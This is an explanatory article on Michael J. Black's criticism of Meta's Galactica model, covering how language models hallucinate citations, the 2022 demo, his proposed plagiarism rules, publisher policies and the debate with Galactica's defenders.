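# Michael J. Black on language-model hallucination and the integrity of the scientific literature

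## Galactica and what Black found when he tested it

Michael J. Black is a computer scientist who works mainly on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Since November 2022 he has also been one of the most quoted critics of using large language models to write science. These models learn to predict the next piece of text, which lets them write fluent passages on request. Black's criticism began with Galactica, a language model that Meta trained mainly on scientific papers and opened to the public for three days. He asked it about subjects he knew, and it produced confident text about papers that did not exist. He concluded that such text would damage the scientific literature.

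Black earned his doctorate at Yale in 1992, worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, taught at Brown University, and in 2011 became a founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. There he led the Perceiving Systems department, which builds computer models of human bodies, their movement and their clothing. His profile page, the institute's *Michael Black*, lists more than 300 peer-reviewed publications. It also discloses research funding from Intel, NVIDIA, Amazon and Meta, whose model he went on to attack. In February 2026 the regional research network Cyber Valley announced that the game developer Epic Games was acquiring Meshcapade, a company Black co-founded. By November 2026 his entry in the network's directory, Cyber Valley's *Prof. Michael J. Black*, listed him as vice president of digital human research at Epic Games and emeritus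 director of the institute.

### How a language model writes, and why it hallucinates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Galactica's has about 50,000), picks one, appends it and repeats. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* likens the process to a word-guessing game. In symbols, the probability of a whole passage is a product of such guesses:

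p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, until the model assigns a high probability to the text in the training collection. The procedure never checks whether a sentence is true. The model still learns many facts, because predicting text well requires them. The largest version of Galactica, for example, could name Kota Kinabalu as the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah. But where a fact is rare in the training text, the most likely continuation may have the right form without being true. Hallucination is the usual word for output that a language model presents as fact but that is false or made up.

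Galactica's developers knew about this. In *Galactica*, the paper that introduced the model, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe hallucination as a drawback of storing information in weights, where separate pieces can blend. They also see a benefit in this blending, which can associate ideas that no single document connects.

### What Meta built

Meta's team wanted to solve information overload. By their count, scientists submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone in May 2022. Search engines help readers find documents but leave people to compare and combine what they find. The team argued that a language model could do some of that work and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They also saw potential for such models to eventually replace document storage and retrieval altogether by storing the knowledge in their weights.

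Galactica's training collection held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. The rest was mostly code and reference works, with a small amount of filtered web pages. The team deliberately kept the collection small for the time, hoping that carefully chosen text would work better than a huge scrape of the internet. They trained five versions of the model, the largest with 120 billion weights, and Galactica outperformed models trained on broader collections on many scientific benchmarks.

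Training on scientific text helped much less with truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat popular falsehoods. The largest Galactica model picked the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT, a general-purpose Meta model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the training data alone could not explain why language models do badly on this test.

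The Galactica team rewrote each citation in the training papers as a short string made up of an opening marker, the cited paper's title, an author's surname, and a closing marker. To get a citation, a user supplies text that ends with the opening marker, and the model fills in the rest. The team also tried identification codes in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate predictions, but the smaller models were more prone to hallucinate them. The team chose titles anyway and noted the trade-off.

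They then tested how often the model named the right paper and compared it with retrieval systems, which look up stored documents. The table shows results for the largest Galactica model and the best of three retrieval systems on each test.

| Test | Items | Galactica | Best retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
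| The same for concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Fill in a citation removed from a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues presented this as an important result, and it is one as a measure of accuracy. But a retrieval system chooses from an index of existing papers, so its wrong answers are real papers that don't fit, while Galactica's can also be titles that nobody ever wrote. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these errors, though the difference is large for a reader who trusts the reference.

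The paper itself makes part of this case. It acknowledges strong reasons to add retrieval in later work, especially for fine-grained facts such as the sequence of a particular protein. Its section on future work also says that language models need some layer of verification before anyone builds products on them, but the public demo had none.

### How a model arrives at a paper that does not exist

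One of Black's questions to the demo was about estimating realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. Thiemo Alldieck and Albert Pumarola have both worked on this. In *Tex2Shape* (2019), Alldieck, Pons-Moll and colleagues inferred the full shape of a body, including the wrinkles in its clothes, from one photograph. In *3DPeople* (2019), Pumarola, Sanchez-Riera and colleagues built a dataset of two million synthetic frames and used it to model the geometry of dressed people. A language model can get from real papers like these to a nonexistent one roughly as follows.

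1. The question becomes the start of the text. Words such as "avatar", "clothing" and "single image" raise the probability of everything that tends to appear near them in computer-vision papers.
2. The model produces a sentence about existing methods. In real papers a sentence like that usually carries a citation, so the marker that opens a reference becomes a likely next token.
3. The title follows, token by token. Suppose it has five slots and three words would fit in each. That makes 3⁵ = 243 well-formed titles, of which the literature contains perhaps two or three. If one of those appeared often in training, the model will probably reproduce it. If none did, the output may start like one real title and finish like another: "Detailed Geometry of Dressed Humans From a Single Video", to make up an example.
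4. After the title comes a surname. Alldieck and Pumarola are both probable here, because their names follow titles like this one in real reference lists.
5. The closing marker ends the reference and the model carries on. The reference is now part of the text that shapes every later guess, so the following sentences may well describe the method and results of the paper that isn't there.

At no step does the program look anything up. A link to a code repository can arise in the same way, since machine-learning papers often include one and a web address is also just text. (This is a reconstruction from the published design. Black showed what came out of the demo, and the output alone does not reveal the probabilities behind it.)

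The resulting fabricated reference has the right subject, the right format and a believable author. A busy reader checks those features, but would have to search to find out whether the paper exists.

### The demo and the thread of 17 November 2022

Meta launched the demo on 15 November 2022 with Papers with Code, a platform that links machine-learning papers to their software. Visitors could ask for a literature summary, a solution to a maths problem or an encyclopedia article. Each output carried a warning in small print: "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The site also had a section on limitations, which The Algorithmic Bridge's otherwise scathing review, *Galactica*, acknowledged. A year later the paper's first author, Ross Taylor, wrote in a comment republished by the software developer Simon Willison (2023) that an overstretched team of eight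 had released a base model without checks. A base model has only learned to predict text, with no further training in how to answer people.

The demo went offline on 17 November, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The "three days" in most accounts therefore includes both the first day and the last. Vice reported that the demo was taken down early on Thursday morning and quoted the project's statement, which thanked the community for its feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now". Researchers could still download the models.

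Black published his nine-post thread on Twitter the same day. He opened by saying that he had asked Galactica about some things he knew and was troubled: "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." The fullest account of the examples is *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, in AI Business. Asked about clothed avatars, the demo returned a fictitious paper and a matching repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, both credited to Pumarola, who worked at Meta's Reality Labs. It also produced the abstract of a paper it credited to Alldieck, then at Google, who had written no such paper.

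Black called this "dangerous" because Galactica's errors sounded authoritative. Readers discard a garbled answer, so it does little harm, but Galactica's answers had the grammar and tone of published research. Black argued that the model had picked up the statistical properties of science writing without the method that makes it trustworthy. "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science," he wrote, and readers would struggle to tell the two apart.

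He also thought the warning label inadequate. *Danger to science* (2022), an article in The Decoder, quotes him as saying that Pandora's box was open and nobody would be able to stuff the text back in. A user can copy a paragraph out of the demo without the warning. Black granted that Galactica was an interesting research project, but he rejected the idea that it would speed up science. He did not think it useful even as a writing aid, which is how Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended it.

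Most of the thread is about what would happen once scientists had tools like this. Black made five predictions, which differ considerably in how firmly he stated them and how easily they can be checked.

1. Generated text will slip into real scientific submissions. Black stated this flatly, with no "might".
2. It will be hard to detect, because it will be realistic but wrong or biased.
3. False citations will spread. Alldieck and Pumarola would collect citations for papers they never wrote, and other authors would then cite those papers in real ones. Black's name for the era this could usher in was "deep scientific fakes", meaning realistic but false scientific text that enters the literature. "What a mess this will be," he added.
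4. The text will influence how people think. This is the vaguest of the five, and he did not spell out what would count as evidence for it.
5. Reviews will be fake too. Here he was joking, at least in part: if science was going to have fake papers, it might as well have fake reviews of them, then fake reference letters for fake academics with tenure at fake universities, at which point he could retire.

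The third is the easiest to test because it only requires checking whether a cited paper exists. Researchers have since searched for fabricated references and machine-written reviews.

Black was one of many critics that week, and press accounts sometimes conflate them. The phrase "statistical nonsense", for example, came from the software engineer Grady Booch. The computer scientist Willie Agnew complained that the demo returned nothing for queries such as "queer theory" and "AIDS". Black reported errors Galactica made in his own specialty and predicted where such errors would end up.

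### How much the tests can establish

One example is enough to show that a model can invent a paper and attach a real scientist's name to it, and Black had at least two. He also knew the people who work on clothed avatars; Pons-Moll, a co-author of *Tex2Shape*, had been a postdoctoral researcher in his department. A paper by Alldieck or Pumarola that he had never heard of would have struck him as odd. A new doctoral student would not have found it odd, and students are among the people most likely to want a literature summary. So the tests support his point about detection fairly well, at least for readers outside a specialty.

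Black's tests cannot give an error rate. "In all cases" sounds like 100%, but Black chose a few questions himself, on narrow topics, and judged the answers himself. His standard, "wrong or biased", was loose enough to cover anything from an invented paper to a slanted summary. If he had drawn even five questions at random from those that scientists actually ask, five failures would have ruled out a true failure rate below about 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation doesn't apply without random selection, and more failures on questions chosen the same way would not have changed that.

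Black's results are consistent with the citation scores that Taylor and colleagues reported. In their first two tests, they asked for the papers behind named concepts. Many of these were as famous as the ImageNet dataset, so the training text repeated the correct answer many times. Black asked open questions about a specialty whose individual papers appear far less often. A model could name the right source for half of a list of machine-learning concepts and still make up papers about clothed avatars.

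## Why Black thinks false scientific text harms science, and the rules he proposed

Black's first thread showed that a language model could invent papers. Five days later, on 22 November 2022, he posted a longer thread of 23 posts explaining why people outside science should care.

1. The public funds science and leaves scientists to govern themselves, largely through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.
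2. That freedom depends on the public trusting scientists to deal with cheats.
3. Scientists are under heavy pressure to publish, so some will cheat if cheating is easy.
4. Language models make it easy.
5. So unless scientists adapt their rules, they put the public's trust at risk, and their self-government with it.

Step 4 is about the money and time it takes to produce a paper. Black later estimated that one paper costs the taxpayer about €100,000. A convincing fake used to take an expert some time to write, so a polished manuscript was weak evidence that someone had done the research. A language model takes away most of that writing time, while the rewards of publishing stay the same. Fraud long predates language models, and companies known as paper mills were already selling ready-made manuscripts, so his argument is mainly about the quantity of fraud.

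The final step of Black's argument is the weakest. Science has kept its self-government through many fraud scandals, and Black doesn't indicate how much more cheating the public would tolerate. Much of the harm he found in Galactica can also occur without cheating. A tired student might carelessly paste in a summary with an invented reference, and a rule against cheating may not cover that.

Black may have held this view before he tested Galactica. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards* page lists a post by him, "Peer Review, Plagiarism, and Authorship in the Age of Large Language Models", whose subtitle is about how science can keep public trust when cheating becomes easy. The post is dated 1 November 2022, two weeks before Meta's demo opened. But the date could be a mistake or a placeholder, because the subtitle closely fits the thread of 22 November.

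### A small change to the definition of plagiarism

On 10 December 2022, ten days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Black proposed a rule for such tools in "Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI", a post on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He started from the definition used by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes many computer-science journals and conference papers. It defines plagiarism as misrepresenting "another's writings or other creative work" as one's own, and it covers unpublished work and paraphrase without proper citation. The ACM wrote this definition when only people could produce such text, so "another" meant another person. Black proposed extending it to the work of another "human or machine" and keeping the rest unchanged.

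One objection is that a machine has no career to damage, so copying from it wrongs nobody. Black grants that this would have some force if harm to the creator were the main reason to ban plagiarism. He thinks the harm to science matters too, because science depends in three ways on attribution, meaning that a paper identifies whose words, ideas or results it uses:

- Scientists need to follow the thread of ideas over time to put a result in context.
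- They need to know what a paper's claims rest on, and to be able to verify the source.
- Universities hire and promote people for their own contributions, so they need to know which contributions those are.

Passing off machine text as one's own makes it harder to judge scientists, trace ideas and check claims. This argument doesn't depend on machines having rights. It also implies that Black's proposal should be judged by whether citing a machine repairs the damage that a missing citation does. Citing a machine works well for judging scientists, but much less well for tracing ideas and checking claims.

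Black's guiding principle was to treat AI output as though it came from a person. He applied it to eight situations.

| Situation | What Black recommends when a machine is involved |
|---|---|
| Help with code, or a useful chat | Acknowledge it, as with a colleague |
| An idea from a conversation | Cite it like a personal communication, with the date |
| Text or data from the web | Cite AI-made material in the same way, with the date |
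| Copying word for word | Use quotation marks and a citation |
| Paraphrasing | Name the AI in the sentence and cite it |
| Proofreading | Accept the help; acknowledgment is optional |
| Ghostwriting | No clean solution |
| Translation | Make the original public, cite it, and name the AI and the date |

### Translation and ghostwriting

A conventional translation has a source text that readers can consult and a credited translator, because translating always involves interpretation. Black proposed the same requirements for AI translations. A researcher who writes a paper in Chinese and wants to publish it in English would put the Chinese version on a public server such as arXiv, have an AI translate it, and submit the English version with a citation to the original and a note of which AI translated it and when. Scientists may not publish the same work twice, even in two languages, and Black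 suspected that journals would not allow his solution either.

Black's rules work best in this case because the Chinese text is complete and public, so any bilingual reader can check whether the English version goes beyond the author's claims.

If a researcher has results and a page of notes and asks ChatGPT to write the paper, there is no full text to compare the output with. Black calls this ghostwriting, because the ideas are the researcher's but the prose is someone else's. He sees two ethical ways to use a ghostwriter: make the writer an author, or declare and name the writer. Listing ChatGPT as an author would answer the plagiarism charge, but authors have to answer for their papers, and Black thought it hard to extend that responsibility to a machine. By his own reasoning, a declaration should still be enough, since he says it doesn't matter whether the ghostwriter is human or machine.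 Yet he concludes that he sees "no clean way to have a machine write your paper for you".

The plagiarism rule doesn't get him there. He had, however, given a separate reason a week earlier.

### Writing as part of doing science

In a thread on 3 December 2022, Black argued that scientists cannot separate writing a paper from doing the science. His examples were early drafts and related-work sections, in which authors describe what others have done. In a 2024 guide for students, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper*, he explained how he uses both.

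Black tells students to draft an introduction before they have any results, because it helps them organize their thoughts. He wants everyone to have a sentence beginning "My hypothesis is", even if the paper leaves it out. His most concrete example is equations, which have to match the code that produced the results. Near a deadline, he often finds that they don't. Writing the equations early can change the science, because the student still has time to spot the bug, change the code and run new experiments. If the equations are left until the end, the student can only describe what the code did, however embarrassing.

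Black also wants students writing a related-work section to group earlier methods by what they share and explain what each group got right and what it missed. Students can find their next project in those gaps. He tells them to trace the reasoning back as far as they can, and complains about papers that claim to be the first to do something but cite nothing from before 2020. A language model can supply a passable list of earlier papers, but a student who accepts the list won't have worked out where the earlier methods fail.

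This is persuasive as advice, but "cannot separate" is too strong. On most papers with several authors, only some of them write, and the others have still done science. Black himself recommends preparing a talk before the paper, because a talk forces the author to explain things in a natural order. So writing prose isn't the only way to get the benefit, and a researcher might get some of it from critiquing a machine's draft. Black's evidence is one successful author's long experience, about 400 papers by his count. That is some evidence, but it doesn't compare people who write their own text with people who don't.

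A narrower, more defensible claim is that someone on the team has to do the thinking a first draft requires, and that a fluent machine-written draft makes it easy to miss when nobody has.

### An idea taken from ChatGPT

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT how to recover the back of a person's clothing from a photograph of the front, and the program suggests a method that works. Black compares this to getting an insight from a chat with Einstein, which an author would credit as "Einstein, personal communication". He says the student should cite ChatGPT and include the date, because the models change and the date identifies the version that produced the idea.

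Black's dated citation makes clear to a hiring committee that the central idea was not the student's. But it largely fails to let readers check the source, which is one of the purposes Black gives for attribution. Einstein's contemporaries could write to him and ask whether he had said something. ChatGPT may answer the same question differently the next day, and its developer may have withdrawn the version the student used. Publishing the whole conversation would establish what the program wrote, but not whether it was correct.

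It can also fail to trace ideas. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine authors who draft a paragraph with ChatGPT and don't know that it closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith. They have never heard of Smith, and ChatGPT doesn't mention her. If they disclose their use of ChatGPT, they avoid taking credit for an idea that wasn't theirs, but Smith still gets none. A citation to ChatGPT might even make readers think there is no earlier source.

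The loss harms science as well as Smith's career. In the same example, García finds an error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller repairs the idea in 1981. Authors who don't know that the idea is Smith's won't know to look for either paper. At best they waste time redoing the work, and at worst they repeat the mistake. Black wanted attribution to prevent this kind of damage.

How much Smith has lost depends on how her idea got into the text. If the authors gave ChatGPT her paper and failed to read it properly, that is ordinary negligence. If the program found the paper through retrieval, a better tool or a more careful user could have recovered the source. The question is harder if the idea came from the model's weights, because the connection to her paper may be invisible to everyone. Earp and colleagues concede that one obscure paper has only a faint influence on those weights. The model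 might have produced the same idea without Smith's paper, in which case it is unclear that anyone has wronged her. They think the claim of wrongdoing is stronger for a well-known paper in a small field, because such a paper probably did contribute.

Their analysis partly supports Black's principle of treating the machine as a person. A senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten her work could pass on her idea in the same way, and thanking the colleague wouldn't help Smith either. But Earp and colleagues point out that AI is used on a much larger scale, and that a program can't share the blame as a colleague can.

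Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. This figure makes Smith's situation more plausible, but it is a poor guide to how often a single chatbot suggestion has a hidden source, because people told to look for overlap will find more of it than an ordinary reviewer would, and a document written entirely by a model is an extreme case.

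Black's wording also assumes that the AI "created the idea". Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, explains why this is hard to establish. A model may have reasoned its way to something new or reproduced someone's work without credit. The training data and the record of the interaction could help settle which happened, but both remain opaque. ChatGPT is the right name to cite if the model did reason its way to the idea, but a reader of the citation usually can't tell whether it did.

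Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine, and his co-authors want definitions of research misconduct to specify that a person can commit it while using AI tools, according to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026). Their change would protect Smith more than Black's, which deals with a student who hides ChatGPT's contribution, because theirs is aimed at a student who skips the background reading and passes on, perhaps unknowingly, what ChatGPT took from Smith. Earp and colleagues are more lenient, and don't consider it conventional plagiarism when authors had no opportunity to credit a source they didn't know existed. The two groups disagree largely about how hard an author should have to search before using an AI-generated idea.

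### Correct credit for false claims

Crediting a language model for a false claim or a fake reference does not correct it. If an author had quoted Galactica's text about a nonexistent paper by Alldieck and cited Galactica with the date, that would have satisfied Black's rule on copying, but the fake paper would still be in the literature for others to cite. The citation would help warn careful readers, but later writers could repeat the text without it as easily as people could copy Galactica's output without Meta's warning.

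Enforcement is another problem. Black wrote that under his definition "all our current policies and processes remain the same", but the usual plagiarism software compares a submission with existing documents, and newly generated text may have no original to match. His argument from public trust concerned people who cheat because it is easy. The new definition classes what they do as cheating but doesn't make it any harder, though a university could use it to bring a charge if, for example, a co-author came forward with the chat logs.

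### What publishers decided

Journals and conferences soon agreed with Black that a machine can't be an author. Nature's *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science* (2023) announced that the journal would not accept a language model as a credited author. Semafor's *Researchers warned against using AI to peer review academic papers* reported in 2024 that the ethics code of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, also rules out AI authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position in 2023, as did the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the ACM. These three bodies also told authors to disclose their use of AI and held people responsible for the result.

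On other points they differed from him. The ACM's 2023 policy lets authors generate text with AI if they fully disclose it. Black had considered such a declaration for ghostwriters but set it aside. The ICMJE's 2023 recommendations tell authors not to cite AI as an author, which is hard to reconcile with his "ChatGPT" and a date. They also warn that AI output can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased, which is nearly the same as Black's complaint about Galactica. They tell authors to review the output carefully, a duty that applies directly to fabricated references. Black's eight cases include no similar duty, although he left the existing obligations of human authors in place.

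Black's citations would be more informative than a general disclosure because they would appear at the relevant point in the text. A note that the authors used ChatGPT "in preparing this manuscript" doesn't identify which sentence or idea came from it. Earp and colleagues considered a more detailed form of disclosure, asking authors to publish all their conversations with a model, but found it impractical because one day's work can involve hundreds of prompts. They also worried about privacy, and about researchers becoming less creative when they know that others will read everything.

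### His later statements

Black's view of writing with AI has softened a little. In December 2022 he called the comparison between ChatGPT and the grammar checker Grammarly a false equivalence, because Grammarly deals with syntax and ChatGPT with meaning. In the 2024 guide on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, he calls ChatGPT useful for cleaning up grammar. He also allows that it could invent a paper's acronym, though he thinks that takes the fun out of it. He had always accepted help with proofreading, so he has changed his mind about the tool more than the principle.

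Black still tells students not to let ChatGPT do the writing. He objected to Galactica because its answers were "wrong or biased", but he finds ChatGPT's sentences grammatical, wordy and imprecise. He says they "don't say much" and lack the insight that only the author has. He still worries that people will assume text is good because it sounds good.

Black has since written about AI's wider effects. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists his July 2024 post "Good-enough AI and the commoditization of intelligence", and in April 2025 it published "The AI tariff?", in which he repeats his view that AI will become a commodity that everyone has. He doesn't discuss scientific publishing in the 2025 piece. He identifies the real risk as joblessness and the social disruption that follows, and expects the societies that handle this best to come out ahead.

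## The defence of Galactica and its place in later debates

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was Galactica's most persistent defender. He made his fullest case in comments on a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*. He described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" that predicted what a scientist was likely to type next, such as text, a formula, a table of results or a list of references. He wrote that Galactica was a research project and that the demo was meant to let people find its weaknesses and give feedback. On Twitter he compared it to driver assistance, which makes driving easier but leaves a person in charge.

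LeCun was right about some of the critics. He complained that most had never tried Galactica, and that others had given it prompts such as "eating crushed glass" and then announced that it would destroy society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Another commenter on the blog added that the critics had found nothing the developers hadn't already disclosed. The developers had warned in Galactica's model card, a description published with the code, that the model often hallucinated, especially on "less popular and less cited scientific concepts".

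Gelman replied that if Meta wanted people to find weaknesses, strange prompts were a legitimate way to do it. In any case, LeCun's complaint doesn't apply to Black, who asked the demo about the research literature in his own field, a use Meta had advertised.

The keyboard comparison is weaker. People who are typing usually know which word they want, so they can reject a bad suggestion at a glance, but they can't do that with a reference they have never seen. Galactica got most citations wrong in its developers' own fill-in test, so a careful writer would have had to look up every one. The linguist Emily Bender asked LeCun whether Meta had run any user studies. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna recount in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, an episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2022), that she was wondering whether tired researchers writing in a second language just before a deadline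 would notice that the text no longer expressed their ideas.

LeCun also argued from experience, saying by 21 November 2022 that if language models made it so easy to flood the world with harmful disinformation, "it would have happened already". The Decoder gave some support for this, noting that people had voiced similar fears about OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, that comparably powerful models had since become freely available, and that no flood of fake news seemed to have followed.

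But this was nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which according to VentureBeat had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. A lack of harm while few people used the technology was weak evidence about what would happen when many did. LeCun was also talking about disinformation campaigns, and we can't infer much from their absence about Black's prediction that false text would slip into papers and be hard to detect.

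### What Ng and Taylor conceded

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a position between LeCun and Black. In a letter to his readers, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), he supported the researchers and called their work impressive, citing the model's results on mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions. He also saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred Meta to assess benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through limited-access trials.

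Ng also explained that inventing facts need not hurt a model in training, which rewards only the prediction of text. Suppose a training paper cites someone, and the model can narrow the name down to 100 equally likely authors. The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the printed name.

- A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 100 names has p = 1/100 and a penalty of about 4.6.
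- A model that puts 90% on "source unknown" and spreads the remaining 10% over the names has p = 1/1,000 and a penalty of about 6.9.

Training therefore favors the model that guesses, because published papers rarely have "source unknown" where an author's name would go. In this illustration, that model will pick the wrong author 99 times out of 100 when someone uses it to write. Ng thought a solution would need a different training objective or, more likely, a model design that optimizes for accuracy.

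Ng thought distrust of Meta explained part of the hostility to Galactica. Stability AI had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards and attracted little criticism. He didn't think the difference in treatment was necessarily unfair, since a company's record matters and big companies can push a product much harder.

Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, conceded more than LeCun did. In the November 2023 comment that Willison republished, he admitted releasing a base model without checks. He said the demo was partly meant to show the team what scientists would ask, because real questions are useful for training a model to answer people. He defended the "good faith" decision to show the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers about hallucination. But he called the demo a "free goal" for journalists, who asked about things outside its domain, and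 said the team should have known better.

So the team released the model to the public partly to collect material for the training it still lacked. That is a sensible way to do research, but it is much harder to defend if the people trying the demo have been told that it can already summarize the literature.

### Black's replies

Black has said that he likes research on language models and that his own group builds systems with them. In a Twitter thread on 9 January 2023, he argued against judging science by its impact alone, and in another on 11 January, he discussed hopes that AI will transform science.

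Black's most direct exchange with LeCun came in August 2024. According to Naik (2024), in *Who killed Galactica*, LeCun blamed Black, the software engineer Grady Booch and the psychologist Gary Marcus by name for killing Galactica. He said that, contrary to their predictions, language models hadn't hurt scientific publishing, "let alone destroyed" it, and had probably helped. Black had predicted a mess, which is much less severe than destruction. Neither man offered evidence in the exchange to settle whether language models had hurt publishing.

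Black answered, "I'm sorry but the truth is that *YOU* killed it, not me." He pointed to the launch-day tweet in which LeCun promised that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The made-up references in Black's test broke that promise. He anticipated the reply that it was only a demo, and asked whether the public could tell the difference when the demo came from Meta with a slick website and a lot of hype. He thought Meta was right to take the demo down and leave the model available to researchers, because this turned Galactica back into a research prototype.

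Black has the stronger argument. LeCun's keyboard comparison and his phrase "generate a paper" describe different tools, and he made the larger claim first. His earlier account also makes it hard to blame the critics for the shutdown. He had written on Gelman's blog that the team was "so distraught" by the reaction that it decided to take the demo down itself, without pressure from management or public relations. In 2023 Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave VentureBeat another reason for taking it down, which was to make sure people weren't misled into using it. Harsh criticism clearly contributed, and LeCun had grounds to object to accusations of bad intent against his colleagues, but Black's thread was about what the model produced.

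### How Black's objection differs from Marcus's and Bender's

LeCun grouped Black with Marcus, but Marcus was worried about society at large. According to The Decoder, Marcus called Galactica a possible "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation and an "epochal event". He reported that 85% of a Galactica article about him was wrong, and said that a decent AI system could have checked such facts online. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, he wrote that Galactica prevaricated just like every other large language model he had seen.

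Bender's more fundamental objection is that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about how word forms are distributed in its training text. On this view, it makes up its correct answers in the same way as its false ones. On her podcast with Hanna, she found it strange that Meta had measured accuracy, since this meant measuring how often made-up text happens to match the world.

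If Meta had made Galactica look up every reference and delete the ones that didn't exist, that would have resolved Black's most concrete complaint, although he would still have wanted scientists to do their own writing. Marcus would have had some of the checking he asked for. Bender's objection would have remained, because Galactica would still have generated the surrounding text from patterns of words.

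Her account of the mechanism fits Galactica well, but she concludes too much from it. A reader who needs the source of a method cares how often the answer is right, and Galactica had been right more often than the retrieval systems.

Bender granted that Black made good points, but she was frustrated that he and others were only now alarmed. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, and suspected that some scientists had ignored such warnings until science was affected. Hanna gave an example of earlier harm, in which the authorities detained a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "harm them". Bender acknowledged that the 2021 paper hadn't considered text masquerading as science, so Black's warning added to it.

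### How later writers used the episode

Press accounts in 2022 mostly treated Galactica as a story about Meta's overconfidence or the limits of the technology. The Conversation compared its fate to that of Microsoft's "infamous racist chatbot". The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Black among several scientists to show how unanimous the reaction was. Al-Sibai, in *Language Moron*, named Marcus as the chief critic. The Next Web drew the broadest conclusion, that language models are "fundamentally unsuited" to tasks where accuracy matters and about as reliable as a random number generator. That last comparison is hard to reconcile with Galactica's citation scores.

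The Decoder more usefully pointed out that researchers might soon turn to general-purpose language models even less accurate than Galactica, so stopping work on Galactica would not solve the problem. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks later.

Later accounts usually compared Galactica with ChatGPT. VentureBeat's retrospective, which doesn't mention Black, presents Galactica as a doomed predecessor whose lessons influenced Llama, Meta's next language model. Pineau said that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use. When Llama came out in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face". Someone leaked Llama's weights within about a week of its release.

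Scholars have used Galactica mainly as a cautionary example. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) invited four groups of researchers to debate that question in the journal PNAS. In their introduction, they cite Galactica as evidence that fabricated information could endanger science. They mention fake papers credited to real authors, which Black had found, but they cite a magazine article for this and don't name him.

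One of the four groups (Bender, Jevin West and the biologist Carl Bergstrom) uses the "Galactica debacle" to argue that language models are the wrong tool for searching and summarizing the literature. They object that such a model writes a claim first and then predicts which citations tend to go with similar text. This accurately describes Galactica, but not a system that retrieves documents and then writes from them. Another group, led by Eric Schulz, replies that calling these programs models of word forms oversimplifies them, because later training on instructions and human feedback makes them much more capable. Galactica's demo had none of that training, so it is a poor test of Schulz's claim.

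Both groups reject Black's view that publishing needs adapted rules. Schulz's group thinks the existing rules are enough because authors already answer for everything they publish, and Bender's group because the rules already forbid the worst uses. Bender's group counts a machine-written first draft as plagiarism, since nobody can trace where the words came from. Schulz's group had GPT-4 write the first draft of its own contribution from meeting notes, and disclosed this with the date. Black had considered almost exactly this case and found no satisfactory way to do it. Two groups of experienced researchers therefore read the same rules in opposite ways, which is a fairly good argument for Black's view that the rules need to be spelled out.

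Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2024) draw broader conclusions from the episode in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, published in AI and Society. They use Galactica's design to explain the gap between Meta's promises and the model's "abysmal outputs". They also argue that language models can't produce strong abductions, meaning new hypotheses that would explain an observation, and that too much control over how scientists find information could leave less room for lucky discoveries. Their abstract doesn't mention Black. Galactica's three days of bad answers can support the first argument, but the other two need different evidence.

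### A fault of the product, the marketing or the technology

Language models in general tend to invent things. Ng's explanation applies to any model trained only to predict text, and ChatGPT soon showed the same problem even though it had received further training. OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched ChatGPT and called it challenging to fix.

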